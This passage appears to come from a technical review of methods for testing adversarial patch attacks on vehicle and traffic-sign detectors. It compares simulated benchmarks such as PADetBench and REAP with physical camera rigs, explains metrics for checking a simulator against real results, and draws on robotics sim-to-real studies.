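A rail can control the camera's position, but it can't cover as many conditions as a simulation. For each attack, PADetBench generates 7,200 images, one for each combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, three places, five distances and 16 viewing directions. A camera on a rail could film all five distances in one run, but it would still need 3 × 10 × 3 × 16 = 1,440 runs. At one minute per run, that is 24 hours for each attack, not counting the time to change the set-up or wait for the right weather.

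PADetBench uses the driving simulator CARLA and includes 23 published attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs. Lian and colleagues ran 48 detectors on the simulated images in 8,256 tests, each with one detector and one set of images. They measured an attack's success as the percentage by which it lowered recall, the share of objects that the detector finds. They also ran the detectors on clean objects and on objects covered in random noise.

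The strongest attacks on vehicles lowered recall by more than 70%, while others never lowered it by as much as 20%. Most attacks on people lowered it by less than 20%. Lian and colleagues think this is because the designers optimised them as flat patches, without allowing for a three-dimensional scene. Most of the vehicle attacks worked poorly against newer detectors, but the most accurate detectors were not always the most robust. No physical study described here compares nearly as many attacks and detectors under the same conditions.

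The attacks also did worse than their original papers had reported. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because the newer detectors are more robust and the benchmark's conditions are harder. The simulator could be another reason, and the paper's main text reports no comparison with photographs that would rule this out. Lian and colleagues also list the unpredictable losses between a digital pattern and a photograph of it as one of the problems with physical tests. Their simulator avoids the losses due to printing, but only because it doesn't simulate printing.

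### Patches rendered onto real photographs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, object that fully simulated scenes sacrifice realism and take a lot of work to build. Their benchmark starts from 8,433 real street photographs containing 14,651 traffic signs, so only the patch is artificial. For each sign, software finds four points on the outline and uses them to tilt and stretch the patch to match. It then adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast with the formula

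$$P' = \alpha P + \beta,$$

where $P$ is a pixel value in the original patch and $P'$ is its value in the picture. The constant $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and $\alpha$ is the difference between the 80th and 20th percentiles. If a sign in shade has percentiles of 0.1 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, then white parts of the patch become 0.4 and black parts become 0.1.

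To check the rendering against real photographs, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a real patch, and rendered the same patch onto the pictures of the bare signs. Pixel values in the rendered and real patches typically differed by 0.11. This check is useful, but it compares how the patches look, not how they affect a detector. An error of that size may or may not matter, because the effect of colour errors depended heavily on the patch in the software test described earlier.

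| | PADetBench | REAP |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Computer-generated | Real street photographs |
| Attack | Computer-generated, on cars, people and signs | Computer-generated patch on a real sign |
| Light | Simulated Sun and weather | Brightness and contrast matched to each sign |
| Choice of views | Any camera position | Only the views in the photographs |
| Main omissions | Printing and the real camera | Printing, glare, and shadows across part of a patch |
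| Camera check in the main text | None | Appearance of 44 rendered patches |

REAP also compares its results with those from the simpler digital tests common in earlier work, which paste a drawing of a sign onto a random background. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, first in the simple test and then on the real photographs. An attack succeeded if the detector found the clean sign but missed or mislabelled the patched one. YOLOF and DINO are newer detectors than Faster R-CNN.

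| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1 → 39.2 | 88.6 → 38.9 | 56.9 → 28.0 |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3 → 56.1 | 91.1 → 52.8 | 72.6 → 38.4 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6 → 82.0 | 100 → 86.1 | 96.4 → 83.5 |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less of a threat than researchers had believed. That is a reasonable reading of the top row, but the largest patches, which the paper describes as about the size of those in Eykholt and colleagues' detector tests, still succeeded more than 80% of the time. The paper also states that the smallest patch raised the share of missed signs by 8 to 12 percentage points on this version of the benchmark, but its table shows increases of 23 to 32 points.

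The benchmark may also draw patches at the wrong size on some signs. A photograph doesn't show how large a sign is, so the benchmark assumes one standard size for each type. If the software assumes that a 24-inch-wide sign is 36 inches wide, it draws a 10-inch patch across 28% of the sign's width instead of 42%, which probably understates the attack's effect.

### A simulator shows only what its makers included

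The main objection to simulation is that a simulator can't reveal an effect its makers left out. REAP shows how much one omission can matter. Turning off its brightness and contrast adjustment raised attack success by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Earlier digital tests that ignored lighting may have overstated attack success by similar amounts, and nothing in those tests would have revealed the error.

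Jiang and colleagues found a related fault in earlier work with CARLA. To optimise an attack, researchers often render the scene in CARLA and the patterned car in a second program. Previous methods passed only positions between the two programs, so the car had the same lighting at noon, at night and in the rain. Jiang and colleagues also passed on the strength, colour and direction of the light. With this correction, detection results were fairly consistent across three kinds of weather and light. But they had no photographs of real cars in the rain, so the consistency could come from the attacks or from the way the simulator renders rain.

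Making a simulator more realistic doesn't remove this objection, because it will always leave something out. In the lamp experiment at Graz, even carefully matched digital colours gave the wrong answer. A laboratory therefore has to measure how accurate its simulator is.

### How to test a simulator against a camera

A *paired test* runs the same attacks along the same paths in a simulator and on a physical rig, and feeds both sets of images to the same detector. The rail's position records let the simulator draw the sign from the matching position for every frame. The Stanford laboratory similarly paired generated images with photographs of its model satellite.

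Without position sensors, an operator can align the real and simulated scenes by eye. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes a display that overlays the simulated objects on the live camera image while a person moves the real objects to match. Clean signs and plain squares also need real and simulated pairs. If the simulated detector misses more clean signs than the real one, the simulator will overstate the effect of every attack for reasons unrelated to the patches.

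The results can agree in several ways. If attack $i$ has a success rate of $S_i$ in the simulator and $R_i$ on the rig, the *mean bias error* over $N$ attacks is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-R_i).$$

The mean signed error shows whether the simulator overstates attacks on average. Positive and negative errors cancel, so a tester should also report the *mean absolute error*, which ignores their signs. The *Pearson correlation*, $r$, ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points on a graph of $S$ against $R$ follow a rising straight line. A *rank correlation* uses only the order of the attacks.

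In this invented example, two simulators predict the success rates of five patches. All figures are in per cent.

| Invented patch | Rig | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 50 | 30 |
| 3 | 25 | 55 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 75 | 50 |
| 5 | 60 | 90 | 45 |
| Mean bias error | – | +32 points | +2 points |
| Mean absolute error | – | 32 points | 14 points |
| Pearson correlation | – | 0.99 | 0.69 |
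| Rank correlation | – | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Simulator A ranks the patches perfectly but overstates their success rates by 30 to 35 points, so it would be useful for choosing which patch to print but unreliable for judging whether a system is safe. Simulator B is closer to the real rates, but it would lead a tester to print patch 4 instead of patch 5. A laboratory would need to publish both the correlation and the mean bias to show A's overstatement and B's ranking errors.

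Subtracting 32 points from each of simulator A's results might correct them for similar patches on the same detector, but the bias could be different for another detector or type of attack. The tester should check the correction on patches that weren't used to calculate it.

A correlation also depends on which results go into it. For the smallest patch, REAP gives average success rates for six detectors, including three that Hingun and colleagues trained to resist patches. Across those six, success rates on the simple test and on the real photographs correlate at about 0.81, although the simple test overstates success by an average of 39 points. But when Hingun and colleagues compared different types of sign, they found no clear relationship between the two tests. The simple test could therefore help someone choose a detector but be useless for predicting which signs are most vulnerable.

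### What did a correlation of 0.924 mean in robotics?

Robotics researchers have compared simulated and real tests in detail, though for ordinary tasks rather than attacks. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built a set of simulated scenes called SIMPLER to predict how well robot-control models would do on real robots. They report an average correlation of 0.924 between simulated and real success.

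Six models were tested on three kinds of task, both with a real robot arm and in simulation. The correlations between the real and simulated results were 0.976 for picking up a drinks can, 0.855 for moving one object near another, and 0.942 for opening and closing drawers. The average is 0.924.

They also introduced a score for ranking mistakes, the *mean maximum rank violation*. When the simulator puts two models in the wrong order, the size of the mistake is the difference between their real success rates. The score is the average of each model's largest mistake. Swapping models with real success rates of 20% and 80% therefore adds much more to the score than swapping models at 50% and 52%. The average for SIMPLER was 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. In the invented example above, simulator A scores 0 and simulator B scores 18 points.

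These results are good, but they come from only six models. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.855 from six points has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.98. Three of the six were the same model at different stages of training, including one stage when training had barely begun. A wide spread in model quality makes a high correlation easier to get. Li and colleagues warn that the correlation can change drastically when the models are about equally good, because small random differences then determine the result.

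The simulated success rates were not accurate in absolute terms. In a more detailed test of the drawer tasks with three models, the gap between real and simulated success was nearly 14 percentage points even in the best version. Li and colleagues say they wanted to predict which model is better, not to reproduce real success rates or replace real tests.

The drawer test also shows that partial realism can be misleading. Li and colleagues replaced the simulated background with a real photograph, which reduced the gap from 27 to 20 points. When they also matched the drawer's surface to the real one, the gap grew to 25 points and the ranking got worse. The gap fell to 14 points only when they matched the robot arm as well. They suspect that inconsistency between parts of a scene confuses the models. A very realistic patch on a crude sign might confuse a detector in the same way.

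Their photographic background works only with a fixed camera, because a flat picture doesn't shift correctly as the camera moves. The background also doesn't capture the objects' shadows accurately. A simulated rail would need a three-dimensional model of the room or street instead.

Later tests have given mixed results. *AutoEval* (2025) compared SIMPLER with its own method, in which real robots run tests automatically, and reports that SIMPLER's scores agreed less well with tests run by people. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) sets a good example in how it reports accuracy. For 22 pairs of robots and tasks, it gives a correlation of 0.97 and a mean absolute error of about 0.04 on its task scores, with individual errors from −0.11 to +0.08, which shows that a simulator can err in either direction. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a simulator based on generated video that had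 a correlation of 0.86 with real results but underestimated success.

### Connecting a simulator to a real vehicle

A laboratory can combine simulation and hardware in one test. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that connects the CARLA driving simulator to physical vehicles and can run in three modes.

| Mode | Physical parts | What the platform can record about the driver |
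|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | None | – |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | A driving cockpit with a human driver | Brain activity, eye movements and interventions |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A real vehicle with a human driver | Brain activity, eye movements and takeovers |

The platform includes ten attacks labeled physical, such as camouflage for cars, but it renders them in software. It supports two small laboratory robots and several commercial cars, including Teslas. In vehicle-in-the-loop mode, the simulation sends control commands to a real vehicle in a copy of the simulated setting.

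The three-page paper doesn't specify whether, in this mode, the vehicle's own camera photographs a printed attack or its software receives simulated images. With simulated images, the brakes, steering and driver are real, but the attack never passes through a lens. Such a test could show whether a driver takes over in time after the software makes a mistake, but not whether a printed patch would have caused it.

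Liu and colleagues suggest judging a driving system by how often drivers have to take over. They report no takeover counts, attack success rates or comparisons between the modes, so the MetAdv paper describes equipment but does not yet show how well simulation predicts physical results.

### How to divide the work

Simulation is best for comparing many attacks and conditions, and a physical rig for measuring how one printed attack affects one camera.

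| Question | Best method |
|---|---|
| Which of 100 patches are worth printing? | Simulation, if a paired test shows that it ranks patches well |
| At which distances and angles should the rig take most of its measurements? | Simulation, with some rig runs elsewhere |
| How often does this printed patch hide a sign from this camera? | Rig |
| Do ink, glare or the camera's processing weaken the patch? | Rig, changing one of them at a time |
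| Does the car stop in time? | Simulation of the car, using detections measured on the rig or road |

The last row describes how Wang, Luo and colleagues used their road measurements. They dropped detections at random in the simulator. A laboratory with a rail could instead replay complete runs, which would keep consecutive misses together.

A laboratory might test 100 patches in simulation and then print ten. The ten should include patches that the simulator rated strong, middling and weak. Testing some of the weak ones on the rig is the only way to find out if the simulator has wrongly rated a dangerous patch as harmless. This mix, plus a plain square and a random pattern, also gives a better estimate of the correlation and bias than the ten strongest patches would. Ten may still be too few for some purposes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a comparison of two simulators whose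 correlations with real results were 0.90 and 0.51, and ten pairs were not enough to tell those correlations apart.

Simulation can also suggest what to test physically. Li and colleagues noticed that, in simulation, one model succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one colouring of the robot arm and in none with another, while a second model was less sensitive to the change. They then wrapped a real arm in gift paper and found the same difference between the models. Predicting an unexpected failure before anyone has seen it is a harder test of a simulator than matching known results it was adjusted to fit.

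Once a laboratory has paired results, it can use many simulated runs to make an estimate from a few physical runs more precise. Suppose a patch hides a sign in 50% of frames over 40 randomly chosen paths on a rail. In simulation, the rate is 70% for those paths and 60% for 2,000 others chosen at random from the same range. The 40 paths were apparently about 10 points more favourable to the patch than average, so a better estimate of the real rate is 50 − 10 = 40%. The simulator's tendency to overestimate the attack's success cancels out because it affects both simulated figures.

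The number of physical runs saved depends on how well the simulator predicts differences between individual runs. If simulated and physical results have a correlation of $\rho$ and simulated runs are unlimited, the best version of this correction can reduce the physical runs needed for the same precision by a fraction of up to $\rho^2$. In robot tests described by *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), simulation reduced the number of real trials by just over 25% and 20% at correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, compared with theoretical limits of 52% and 35%. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that adding simulated runs did not improve precision where the correlation was low.

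This correction applies only to the range of conditions from which the tester chose the physical runs. If those runs all took place in a dry room, the laboratory can't use them to correct 2,000 simulated runs in fog, and should report the fog results as predictions. The laboratory should also repeat the paired test after changing the camera, printer or detector, since any of these changes could alter the simulator's bias.
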